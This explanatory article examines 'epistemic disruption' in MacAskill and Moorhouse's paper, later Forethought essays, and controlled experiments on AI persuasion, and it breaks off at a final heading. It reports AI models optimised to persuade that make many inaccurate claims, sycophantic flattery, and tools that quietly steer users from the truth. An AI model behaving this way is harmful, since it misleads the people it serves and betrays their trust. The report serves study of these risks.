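# Epistemic disruption in MacAskill and Moorhouse's "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion"

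## What the paper argues

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use the term "epistemic disruption" for the large effects, good and bad, that very advanced AI could have on how individuals and societies reason. Their paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses this as part of the problems that would arise if AI took over scientific research and sped it up enormously. They have in mind AI that persuades people, checks facts, makes forecasts and comes up with its own arguments. They expect the overall effect on reasoning to be positive, but think enough could go wrong along the way that people should start preparing now.

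The paper comes from Forethought, a small research nonprofit in Oxford funded by private donations. According to its *About us* page, its staff study how to manage the move to a world with superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. MacAskill was an associate professor of moral philosophy at Oxford before joining. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists the Centre for Effective Altruism among the organisations he co-founded. Moorhouse was a researcher at Forethought when the paper appeared. According to Forethought's *Fin Moorhouse* page, he had earlier worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre.

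### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse begin with a thought experiment in which every invention, discovery and political idea from 1925 to 2025 arrives in the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev.

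If everything sped up tenfold, the same history would happen faster. But human thought, conversation and learning would not speed up, and neither would the schedules of parliaments and regulators. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version of the thought experiment, in which technology changes as much as it did between 1925 and 2025 but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People in that world would make worse decisions, however clever they were.

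*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* bases its case for an intelligence explosion mostly on how fast research effort could grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that, on current trends, the research effort AI systems could supply grows at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4%. Once AI can do nearly all the thinking that research requires, total research effort grows at roughly the AI rate. In their model, which allows for ideas getting harder to find and researchers getting in one another's way, a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to rise about 600-fold over the decade. They increase this requirement to 10,000-fold because experiments are slow and equipment is scarce. Their conservative scenario, in which training runs have stopped growing, still gives a ten-million-fold rise. They conclude that an intelligence explosion is more likely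 than not this century and could easily start in the next ten years.

Such a period would throw up what they call grand challenges, developments whose handling significantly changes the value of present and future life. A footnote makes this exact. Let *V*₀ be the value of immediate, painless human extinction, and *V*₁ the value of a civilisation in which everyone has perfect moral motivation and works together for the best outcome. A development is a grand challenge if decisions about how to handle it change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least

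0.001 × (*V*₁ − *V*₀),

or 0.1% of the distance between the two. The probabilities are those an idealised observer would assign at the time. The values are the correct ones or, if no values are correct, those that people would prefer on reflection.

The threshold is lower than it may seem, since a one-in-ten chance of permanently losing 1% of everything at stake would fall exactly on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse set it low because they want a wider category than existential risk, which covers only threats to humanity's whole long-term potential. Their list includes AI takeover, new weapons, seizures of power and the ownership of outer space.

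MacAskill and Moorhouse never estimate where epistemic disruption falls on this scale. They include it because better or worse reasoning will lead to better or worse decisions about most of the other challenges too.

### Four ways reasoning could get worse

The discussion of epistemic disruption takes up roughly 1,100 words in a paper of more than fifty pages. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue from historical parallels, financial incentives, and a few studies cited in the footnotes. They give no model or probabilities for the harms, so each proposed harm is best read as a testable causal hypothesis.

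**Super-persuasion** is the use of AI to argue for any claim, true or false, more skilfully or at greater scale than people can. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that perhaps ten billion dollars a year is spent on propaganda and hundreds of billions on digital advertising. Advertisers also get quick feedback, so they can test and revise their messages. Once AI can write fluent arguments aimed at narrow groups, anyone could have the equivalent of an army of first-rate lawyers, lobbyists and marketers, and people without strong defences would come to believe more falsehoods.

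The propaganda figure is uncertain. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" takes it from *Risks from AI persuasion*, a 2021 essay by Beth Barnes, who guesses at tens of billions and adds that she has seen no estimate that seems reliable. The argument depends little on this figure, because the money in advertising is enough incentive to build persuasive AI. Barnes's essay is more useful on why persuasion suits machine learning. She calculates that, at $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for about 30 million ten-minute conversations in which people talk to an AI and then report their opinions, which would provide a great deal of training data.

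She also gives reasons for doubt. Humans evolved among other humans who were trying to manipulate them, so few easy tricks should be left, and political canvassing seems to have very small effects. She replies that persuasion today involves little personal attention. A spouse or friend shifts people's views far more than a leaflet does, and AI could supply that kind of attention in bulk. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues in which persuasiveness rose only with the logarithm of a model's size, so each tenfold increase in size added about the same small amount.

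**Stubbornness against persuasion** sets in when people notice how persuasive AI can be. If AI can argue well for anything, a good argument is much weaker evidence that its conclusion is true. In probabilistic terms, which the paper doesn't use here, an argument supports a claim only to the extent that it would have been harder to produce if the claim were false. When AI can make an equally convincing case either way, it is sensible not to be swayed by a convincing case. But people who dismiss every argument will dismiss sound ones too, and will miss out on the useful applications of AI to reasoning. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that this could happen even if misinformation never changes anybody's mind.

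Information overload could also disrupt decision-making, even without lies or suspicion. Events during an intelligence explosion would be so complicated and fast that decision-makers might be unable to judge between conflicting pieces of AI advice, even when much of that advice is accurate and reasonable. For example, a minister might have one afternoon to choose between five competent briefings that disagree.

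**Viral ideologies** are bundles of ideas that spread widely despite being wrong or harmful. The paper's examples are the centuries-old lie that Jews killed Christians for their blood, the beliefs about witches that led to tens of thousands of executions, and fascism, which was defeated by military force rather than by argument. Some belief systems persist because they teach believers to ignore or reinterpret contrary evidence.

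On this account, the need to survive has been one of the things limiting false beliefs. A farmer who is badly wrong about when to sow goes hungry. In a rich, automated world, survival and success would depend less and less on what a person believes, so this check would weaken. Meanwhile, people could use AI to search for the most contagious version of an idea, perhaps fast enough to overwhelm the ordinary processes that correct errors. History supports this mechanism only partly. Survival pressure seems to have corrected beliefs about crops much better than beliefs about neighbours. Belief in witches flourished in societies where survival was hard, presumably because it did the accusers little harm.

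**Ignoring new crucial considerations** is the fourth harm. A crucial consideration is a new idea or fact that would require a major change of plans if people took it seriously. AI research might turn up several, as unsettling as heliocentrism or evolution. Taking them seriously could be destabilising, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think the bigger danger may be that people ignore them. Institutions are slow, some people profit from the old methods, and a public that has grown stubborn about AI arguments will dismiss even the true and important ones.

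### Gullible and stubborn at the same time

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" lists both super-persuasion, where AI changes people's minds too easily, and stubbornness, where hardly anything does. These look like opposite predictions, and the paper doesn't explain how they fit together. A sceptic could complain that any result would confirm one or the other.

Some people may trust AI-produced information too much and others too little, and one person may do both, depending on the source. Barnes describes how someone who fears manipulation by other people's AI has a reason to shut out everything from outside their group, and to keep their children away from it, while still trusting the group's own AI. Forethought sketched a similar future in April 2026, in which people retreat from persuasive junk into bubbles that their own AI systems filter. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI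 for Epistemics"?* divides the useful work into making AI systems better at reasoning and addressing the social side, where people might trust AI-produced information too little or too much.

Super-persuasion and stubbornness both make a person worse at telling good arguments from bad. Suppose the person accepts a sound argument with probability *s* and an unsound one with probability *u*, so that the gap *s* − *u* measures this ability. Super-persuasion raises *u* and stubbornness lowers *s*, and either change shrinks the gap. If both happen at once, the average amount of persuasion might not change. So an experiment that measures only how far AI moves opinion can miss what matters, which is whether true claims move people further than false ones.

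### Three ways it could get better

The paper gives the benefits about as much space as the harms. MacAskill and Moorhouse start with checking facts and arguments. They think fact-checking organisations have little influence today because few people use or trust them, and because correcting one claim rarely changes someone's political outlook. They think Community Notes, the system on X that attaches context to posts, has done better, largely because it quickly supplies a written explanation where people are already reading. They suggest AI could do the same for far more claims. It could also check arguments, point out subtle manipulation, including by other AIs, and keep talking for as long as the user wanted. They cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, cut belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%.

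MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that such a system could earn trust by building up a track record or by including some form of voting, as Community Notes does. A track record matters even more for their second benefit, automated forecasting, because forecasts can be checked independently against what happens. They acknowledge that expert forecasters were still ahead of the best models when the paper appeared, but they expect AI to overtake the experts. They suggest that a model could be trained by giving it data up to 2015, having it predict 2016, and continuing year by year.

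MacAskill and Moorhouse then go further, writing that trust an AI has earned on checkable questions "could even generalise to more controversial and less easily verifiable domains". People might extend their trust this way, but it may not be warranted. A good record on elections and mathematics is some evidence of good judgement about, say, the rights of digital minds, but nobody can directly check an AI's answers about those rights. A system might do very well on the checkable questions and still be subtly biased on the others. The passage doesn't argue that the two skills go together.

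That matters for the third benefit, augmented or automated wisdom, because almost all of it lies in domains where answers can't be checked. AI social scientists might predict a policy's effects before a government commits to it, and AI advisers might draft better regulations or spot old ones that need repealing. Eventually AI might match or outperform people at philosophy, ethics and large-scale strategy, including the strategic questions about the intelligence explosion that MacAskill and Moorhouse are trying to answer.

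MacAskill and Moorhouse give one more reason for optimism in a single sentence at the end. They write that in a competitive and open market, "human users will (we assume) prefer honest, truthful, and reliable models", so selection will favour those traits. They are right to flag the assumption, but the argument also depends on an unstated one, that users can tell which models are honest. Users who can't tell will reward whatever seems honest, and agreement seems honest to most of us. Barnes warned in 2021 that training on naive customer feedback tends to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear.

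MacAskill and Moorhouse raise a similar worry later in the paper. They say that decision-makers might follow only the advice they find intuitively appealing, and that government officials already pick advisers partly for loyalty and ideological conformity. People who choose human advisers that way would probably choose AI advisers the same way.

The forecast that AI's effect on reasoning will "likely be *positive* overall" is based mostly on the three benefits and this sentence about the market. The authors don't weigh the two lists against each other. Forethought's April 2026 article is more guarded: "it could go either way".

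### Why not leave it to superintelligence?

An obvious objection to the whole paper is that alignment is the only thing worth working on today. If superintelligent AI turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals at odds with human interests, it will take over and nothing else will matter. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve their other problems.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, there is little point in spending more now on searching for drugs by hand. For epistemic disruption, however, they argue that AI that can damage or improve society's collective reasoning may well arrive "before we can use AI to competently govern epistemically disruptive AI".

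MacAskill and Moorhouse assert this ordering more than they argue for it, but Barnes's essay gives a reason. A system can learn to persuade from conversations that last minutes or hours, whereas planning over months is much harder to train. She gave a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion would arrive at least a year before long-range strategic planning, and 30% each for AI companions and AI assistants that have a more moderate influence on their users' opinions. She called these numbers "very made-up". Even taken at face value, they make an early problem a serious possibility but not the expected outcome, which is probably enough for an argument about preparation.

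*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also argues that people who remain in charge will act on the knowledge and beliefs they already have, which may not adapt quickly enough once change speeds up. It adds that advice helps only if people take it, and officials may not know the tools or trust them, since trust takes time to build. Handing the problem to a superintelligent adviser therefore requires a public, or at least a government, that can recognise good advice from a machine and is willing to act on it, and stubbornness would take away that ability and willingness.

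### What they propose

Some of the paper's recommendations are meant to improve reasoning directly. The broadest is to build helpful tools early. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the order in which technologies arrive is not fixed and that a few months could matter a lot. They want assistants that check claims in real time, forecasters better than any human, AI policy advisers and AI tutors for politicians, all in wide use before the intelligence explosion is under way.

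MacAskill and Moorhouse also want developers to take care over model specifications, the documents that set out how their AI should behave. A good specification would discourage sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and have the model present a range of ethical considerations instead of promoting one narrow ideology. Norms that developers set now could carry over to superintelligent advisers.

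Public servants need access as well. When the paper appeared, American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the strongest models available to everybody else. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that governments relax their own rules, sign confidentiality agreements with the developers and start training staff.

The most unusual proposal is to agree in advance on what would count as the start of the intelligence explosion, such as AI having automated 50% of the labour of machine learning researchers. Otherwise, if each advance in AI is modest, there may never be a moment when everyone accepts that something extraordinary has begun. Agreeing beforehand would settle at least one argument before the period when arguments become hardest to judge. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't specify who would do the measuring, and AI companies hold most of the relevant data.

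Forethought's March 2026 follow-up, *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, turns some of these ideas into plans for new organisations. One would test AI models for epistemic integrity and hold developers to their own specifications. Another project would collect public figures' past statements, score them against what happened and publish a reliability rating. Forethought expects most of the benefit of such tools to come from changed incentives, because a politician or pundit who expects an automatic check has less reason to mislead.

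## Later arguments about whether AI will help or harm reasoning

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", published in March 2025, forecast that AI's effect on reasoning would be positive overall. In an April 2026 article on the good, the bad and the ugly possibilities, Forethought argued that it could go either way. The article doesn't discuss the earlier forecast, so it isn't exactly a retraction. Forethought now thinks it "decently likely" that people's ability to work out what is true will become much better or much worse than it has been historically. That view is not simply more pessimistic, since it makes a middling outcome less likely in both directions.

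### How a small lead could grow

The case for extreme outcomes rests on feedback loops. People with good information and good reasoning tools can more easily recognise what would improve their reasoning further, so they pick better tools, which makes the next good choice easier still. Reasoning can also get worse in the same way, because someone who relies on a misleading source is worse at noticing that it misleads. Forethought's historical examples are the Scientific Revolution for improvement and cults for decline. A cult that makes its members live together and drop their doubting friends cuts them off from the people most likely to talk them out of it.

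AI adds a feedback loop through training data. When a model writes something false and the text ends up online, developers collect it to train the next model, which is then more likely to repeat the falsehood. The loop also reinforces accurate text. Propagandists could even harm themselves, since their own AI would learn from the falsehoods they spread, though Forethought also considers that elites might keep good information for themselves.

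Early products also shape demand. People learn what to expect from an AI by using the first popular assistants, and those expectations determine what companies can sell next. If people get used to an assistant that flatters them, a blunt one will seem broken. This is a problem for the 2025 paper's remark that a competitive market will select for honest models, because the remark treats users' preferences as fixed.

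How much this matters depends on the factor by which errors grow or shrink as each generation of models passes them to the next, which nobody has estimated. For illustration, an error multiplied by 1.1 each generation would be 2.6 times as large after ten generations, while one multiplied by 0.9 would shrink to about a third of its size. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) makes a similar point with a formal model of the feedback between people's reliance on AI and the quality of the data AI learns from. This feedback can produce improvement, a steady state or decline, depending on how much people rely on AI. The model offers hypotheses to test and doesn't measure which of these paths the world is on.

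### Why corrections might come too late

Feedback between beliefs and sources is old, yet it hasn't driven every society into enlightenment or delusion, so something must limit it. One limit is labour. Distorting the truth takes accomplices, and greater distortion provokes more opposition and leaves fewer people willing to help. Keeping standards high also takes effort, which people stop making when everything seems to be working. The other limit is adaptation. When deception spreads, people lose trust and invent new ways of checking, and liars become subtler as checking improves.

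Forethought thinks AI could weaken both. Automated labour makes it cheap to keep pushing in one direction. AI also changes the information around people and institutions much faster than they adapt.

Defenders have AI too, which weakens the point about speed. A footnote to the article sketches two cases. In one, people drift into AI-filtered bubbles, their employers have no mandate to interfere, and regulators arrive too late. In the other, readers adopt tools that trace where claims come from, and politicians switch to more evasive language, but the tools still help a lot because provenance is hard to fake. So the outcome may depend on whether a given technology favours attack or defence, a question Forethought admits it hasn't explored deeply. There is also some limit to the damage, because people aren't infinitely suggestible and reality or a foreign newspaper will often contradict a lie,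 although AI might make such outside checks harder to reach.

Some of the damage wouldn't require persuading anyone. AI makes it easy to produce content, including interactive content, that absorbs people's attention. Attention-grabbing ideas could then crowd out true ones, and people would have less time to check claims or organise with others. Such content could be called a "superstimulus", meaning an artificial stimulus stronger than the natural ones people evolved to respond to, as sweets are sweeter than fruit. Neither the paper's section on epistemic disruption nor the April article uses the word. The paper's closest concept is the viral ideology, but a superstimulus needn't carry any ideas. An experiment on persuasion wouldn't detect the harm if someone spent six hours a day with an entertaining AI companion and acquired no false beliefs, but missed everything they needed to know about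 an election.

### Thinking less

In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) describe three main mechanisms by which AI could make a society's reasoning worse. One is persuasion and manipulation, including unintended kinds such as sycophancy. Another is cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool. The third is feedback loops, which they expect to narrow the range of ideas that people and AI systems draw on. They think this is already making ideas more alike. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a persuasion experiment by Kobi Hackenburg, one of the paper's thirty authors, and, as a hopeful sign, an experiment on conspiracy beliefs by three of the others.

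The 2025 paper doesn't include offloading among its four harms. People have always offloaded some thinking onto tools such as notebooks and calculators, but Yang and colleagues argue that AI allows it in a qualitatively different way. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes one version, belief offloading, in which people let an AI system take over how they form and maintain their beliefs. This then affects how they act and what else they believe. For example, someone might ask an AI what to think about an immigration bill and then vote accordingly.

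These mechanisms could reinforce one another. People who are out of practice at weighing arguments are presumably easier to persuade, and what they then write becomes training data. Yang and colleagues still think AI could be "an unprecedented lever for improving epistemics", though not by default.

### When it is rational to ignore a good argument

A made-up example puts numbers on the point that stubbornness can be sensible. Suppose that people can find compelling arguments for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Someone who thinks a claim 50% likely then hears a compelling argument for it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the claim is true becomes

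(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Now suppose AI can supply compelling arguments for 95% of claims of both kinds. The same calculation gives

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.5.

The argument might be word for word the same, but hearing it is no longer a reason to believe its conclusion. A listener who hasn't noticed the change will still become 80% confident in the claim, even if only half of such claims are true. Wary listeners who hear the same arguments can instead become hard to persuade.

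*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper by a Cambridge philosopher in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, develops the general version of this worry. Philosophers call a fact an undercutting defeater if it breaks the link between some evidence and a conclusion without counting against the conclusion itself. For example, if a wall looks red and you then learn that a red lamp is shining on it, the wall may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a reason to think so. The paper argues that widespread, highly persuasive AI would similarly undercut beliefs people form through argument. Its premises are that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes, and that difficulties in training make it plausible that such AI won't be reliably truthful. The second premise matters because a persuasive AI's arguments would still be good evidence if it were just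 as reliably truthful.

The worked example leaves out people's ability to examine an argument's reasoning. Suppose a checking tool passes 90% of the AI's arguments for true claims and only 30% of its arguments for false ones. Someone who thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true should raise that to 75% after hearing an argument that passed, because such arguments are three times as common for true claims. Refusing to be persuaded by any argument is therefore rational only for people who have no decent way of checking, and a lot depends on whether AI makes checking easier as quickly as it makes arguing easier.

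In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna thinks some worries about persuasive AI may be overblown, and notes research that found AI roughly as persuasive as humans in many contexts. McKenna's main concern is that a few powerful actors could dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments that people draw on when they discuss moral and political questions. They could do this without superhuman persuasion. Compelling arguments would then be plentiful for claims those actors liked and scarce for other claims, regardless of which were true.

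### Tools that nobody can check

A checking tool helps only if it is accurate and people know roughly how accurate it is. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* considers what happens once AI does most of the work of building such tools. Anyone with enough computing power could then build strong ones quickly. The hard part would be getting people to trust the right tools and ensuring that those tools are accurate even where accuracy is hard to verify.

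The main difficulty is the lack of ground truth, an independent check on whether an answer is right. AI is so good at programming partly because developers can test whether code works. They have no similar test for whether conceptual research has clarified a question or merely satisfied the reader. If they train a system on what people find helpful, they may end up training it to be persuasive. Forethought uses the term epistemic misalignment for powerful tools that steer people away from the truth without anyone noticing. The problem is a form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people optimise for it.

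A tool can go wrong like this without seeking power, and the stakes could still be enormous. People following its advice might hand the universe to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreat minds that are. If a second AI judges the first, someone still has to judge the second. Errors might shrink or compound at each step, which is the unknown *k* again.

A serious objection to the optimistic case as a whole is that developers can improve AI fastest where answers can be checked quickly and easily, as in mathematics and programming. Answers in philosophy and long-range strategy can't be checked this way. Users do react at once to being pleased, however, so AI may become good at flattery and plausible argument long before it becomes wise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also predicts uneven progress, but it expects progress to speed up most in fields that advance through pure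 reasoning or simulation, and least in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. On that account, philosophy should advance quickly because it needs no experiments. If the objection is right, philosophy will lag, and an intelligence explosion could produce new weapons and new kinds of minds well before any good advice about them.

An optimist can answer that general reasoning may improve in other ways, for instance if models get better at noticing their own mistakes. Forethought also thinks most tools can become fairly useful by relying on the underlying model's generally sensible judgement. But it expects the lack of ground truth to become a problem when developers try to make the tools very good, as the "automated wisdom" in the 2025 paper would have to be.

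Forethought's other main worry is trust lock-in. People adopt tools they trust, and they trust tools that many others have adopted, so an early favourite could keep its position without deserving it. Its maker might have a political agenda, but Forethought thinks it more likely that the tool would just be mediocre and that commercial incentives would lead it to recommend itself over its rivals. *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, a speculative forum post, describes a possible later stage in which rival coalitions have each handed their resources to a favoured reasoning agent and the agents trade with one another.

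Forethought still recommends getting some tools into use early, even before they are very good. It argues that some tool will get the first-mover advantage anyway, so people who worry about lock-in shouldn't hold back. The argument is reasonable for forecasting, where a track record would expose a bad tool, but much weaker for philosophy, where even well-meaning builders can't easily tell whether their tool deserves the lead. Forethought seems to recognize this, since it worries about adoption "coming too easily" in conceptual research.

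### Disruption or collapse

The essay *Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse* criticizes the 2025 forecast more directly. It accepts all four harms but argues that MacAskill and Moorhouse badly underestimate them. "Disruption" suggests problems that people can manage, while the essay predicts something closer to a breakdown in how humanity decides what is true.

On this view, each of the paper's remedies depends on stability that an intelligence explosion would destroy. Community Notes works because users who disagree about facts still mostly agree on what counts as evidence. Forecasters earn trust by building a track record, and there won't be time to build one. When people's basic beliefs are under attack, they may prefer AI systems that offer comfort and a coherent story to ones that tell them hard truths.

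Moorhouse replied in a comment that he didn't see why people would lose trust in every source at once. He argued that anyone can examine a source's reasoning, though it takes painstaking work, and warn others when it's bad, and that people already defer to experts on many questions. He added that people get things right when mistakes would harm them. For example, a young-Earth creationist still knows which side of the road to drive on. This last point is hard to reconcile with his own paper's warning that false beliefs will harm people less in a rich, automated world, because people would then have less reason to get things right.

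The author now describes much of the essay's wording as "overly dramatic and not carefully reasoned enough". The author is now 70% confident that some form of epistemic collapse will occur during an intelligence explosion, but only 30% confident in the essay's specific claims, which include AI copies of dead relatives and an underclass of people who refuse cognitive enhancement. A March 2026 update adds that Forethought's proposed tools would probably prevent a collapse if society managed to implement them, which the author calls "a big if".

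### Five tools

Those proposals appear in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025). The most familiar is "community notes for everything", which would extend X's system across the internet. AI would write the notes, and another AI would predict whether a broad range of readers would find them helpful, so that a note could appear before a false story spread. The predictions would then be checked against readers' actual reactions. Forethought put the cost at roughly one to ten cents per tweet, which is trivial for anything with thousands of readers. This system would be faster, but it wouldn't give readers shared standards of evidence, and without those, few notes will win broad approval.

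Rhetoric highlighting is close to the checking tool in the worked example. It would split a text into claims, compare its citations with the works cited, and mark loaded language, selective quotation and buried assumptions. Forethought estimates that highlighting an hour's reading could require 3 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process, costing between one dollar and hundreds of dollars at 2025 prices. It therefore suggests starting with people such as journalists, peer reviewers and legislative staff. Highlighting would give wary readers a better option than rejecting every argument, but it might fail against a highly persuasive text that contains no recognisable trick.

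A reliability tracker for public figures would score their past factual claims, predictions and promises separately. This partly answers the complaint that track records take time to build, because the statements already exist. AI forecasters could also build a record early by practicing on past years, as the 2025 paper proposed. But a record from calmer years might not carry over to an intelligence explosion, and people whom the tracker rates badly will have a strong incentive to discredit it. For controversial subjects, Forethought suggests letting users choose which sources to trust. That might help adoption, but it could also leave each political camp with its own set of ratings.

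Epistemic virtue evaluations would test AI models themselves. In a "flip test", the tester swaps the company or ideology attached to a position and sees whether the model's judgement changes. The tester can check for sycophancy in the same way, by swapping the opinion the user seems to hold. These tests are meant to help users tell which models are honest. They don't need an answer key, so they work even in ethics, but a model that is consistently wrong can pass them. They also can't make people prefer honesty to comfort. Forethought expects that most people will never look at the results, and hopes to reach those people through journalists and developers.

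The most ambitious tool is provenance tracing, which would let a reader follow any claim back through its citations to the original data, with a reliability score for each link and warnings about sources that only cite one another. It would help counter trust lock-in, because outsiders could inspect the basis for a tool's assessments. But the scores would come from AI judgements that depend on other AI judgements, so errors could accumulate, and the system would be most useful at a scale that is hard to reach.

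All five tools do the most good when many people benefit from them, but most people won't go looking for them. Forethought proposes building them into platforms people already use, or giving them to experts who then inform everyone else, much as weather satellites improve the forecasts of people who never see satellite data. It hopes this could tip society into a "high-honesty equilibrium", in which lying is rare enough that other people bother to expose it. In a low-honesty equilibrium, lying is so common that nobody is seriously punished for it. This is why a modest tool might have a large effect, but platforms would have to adopt it, and those that earn their money from attention may not want to interrupt their users with corrections.

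### What arguments alone can settle

Reasoning like this can show that an outcome is possible and what it would depend on. Anyone who accepts Bayes' rule should accept that AI could make stubbornness rational even if nobody lied. But we can't learn from the rule whether AI can produce compelling arguments for 95% of false claims, or whether people would notice if it did. Similarly, the argument about feedback loops shows that early choices could matter a great deal, but not whether errors grow or shrink from one round to the next.

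The 70% in *Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse* and the "likely" in the 2025 paper are both guesses about such quantities. Researchers can now measure some of these quantities by having AI argue for true and false claims and comparing how much people change their views, or by testing whether users prefer an assistant that flatters them.

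## Controlled experiments on persuasion and correction

Two experiments that MacAskill and Moorhouse cited in March 2025 were fairly reassuring. Larger models wrote political messages that were only slightly more persuasive than those of smaller models, and conversations with GPT-4 weakened belief in conspiracy theories for a couple of months.

Later experiments broadly support both findings but make them less reassuring. A model's size still has a fairly small effect on how persuasive it is, but there are other ways to make it persuasive. The kind of conversation that reduces belief in conspiracy theories can also increase it.

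### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

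Leading models shifted opinion by about 10.6 points. The researchers estimate that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would shift it by about 12.2 points, and one trained with a hundred times as much by about 13.8. But two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, which OpenAI had trained differently in the later stages, differed by 3.5 points, more than the estimated gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

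The team also tried to make models more persuasive. In the most successful training method, a model wrote at least a dozen candidate replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would change the listener's mind most. Open models shifted opinion by 7.3 points without this method, and it added another 2.3. With it, a small model that anyone can download became about as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a big developer's safeguards wouldn't stop someone who wanted a persuasive AI.

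Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Giving it information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point. Barnes had expected personal attention to make AI persuasive. In these experiments the amount of information in the model's messages mattered much more, though a nine-minute chat with an unfamiliar AI is a weak test of her idea.

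The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Fact-checks rated 81% of claims across all the models as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when the researchers told it to rely on information and 78% under other instructions. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, with 30% of its claims inaccurate. The false claims themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since one model told to fabricate information made more of them but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to make many factual claims quickly runs out of accurate ones.

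### AI against human persuaders

The research behind McKenna's doubts about super-persuasion mostly used older models and ordinary people with little reason to try hard. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave the human persuaders a much better chance in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In 18,978 typed conversations, participants talked to a person or an AI without knowing which. The human persuaders included elite debaters, who chose the policy issues. All of these debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

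| Persuader | Preparation and incentives | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None; £10 bonus for the best tenth | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week ahead; £140 an hour; prizes up to £1,000 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations; prizes and a bonus for each conversation | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research; prizes and bonuses | 8.3 |
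| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to use information | About 13 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness improved too little to distinguish from chance.

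The AI normally replied almost instantly with about 294 words. When the researchers made it wait about 92 seconds and write about 55 words, much as the debaters did, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. So the AI's advantage over experts seems to come more from speed and volume than from better individual arguments. This still counts as super-persuasion, which covers greater scale as well as greater skill, and outside an experiment nobody has much reason to slow the AI down.

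It is less clear why volume persuades. The restriction changed the length of messages, the delay and the number of claims together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the claims. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did, but the groups also differed in other ways. A listener might be moved by each extra fact, by the one fact in thirty that matters to them, or by the impression that the other side has a lot to say.

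The same team also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, and gave participants a £1 bonus that they could keep or donate. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. People may be harder to persuade when more than £1 is at stake.

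In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again. Among those who answered, one conversation with the highly persuasive AI still had a small effect on opinion after five to ten months, down from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months.

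In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertisements. They ran two experiments with 19,145 participants in all. In the first, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 20 percentage points, while a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. Chatbots also reduced support for a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with about 6 for an advertisement, although the advertisement's figure comes from an earlier experiment because a technical fault stopped the video from playing. A typical conversation lasted seven turns and included more than 600 words from the chatbot, so it probably took up far more of people's attention than a short video did. A campaign can also show a video to millions of people who would never agree to a chat.

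In the second experiment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted opinion by about 19 percentage points, GPT-5 by 16, Google's Gemini 3 by 15 and xAI's Grok 4 by 12. The instruction to use information, copied from the 2025 British study, made no difference overall. It seemed to help Claude and Grok, but it cut GPT-5's effect from about 20 points to 11. Chen and colleagues also found that conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. That analysis is only correlational, but it suggests that the role of the volume of facts in persuasion is not settled.

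### Truth against falsehood

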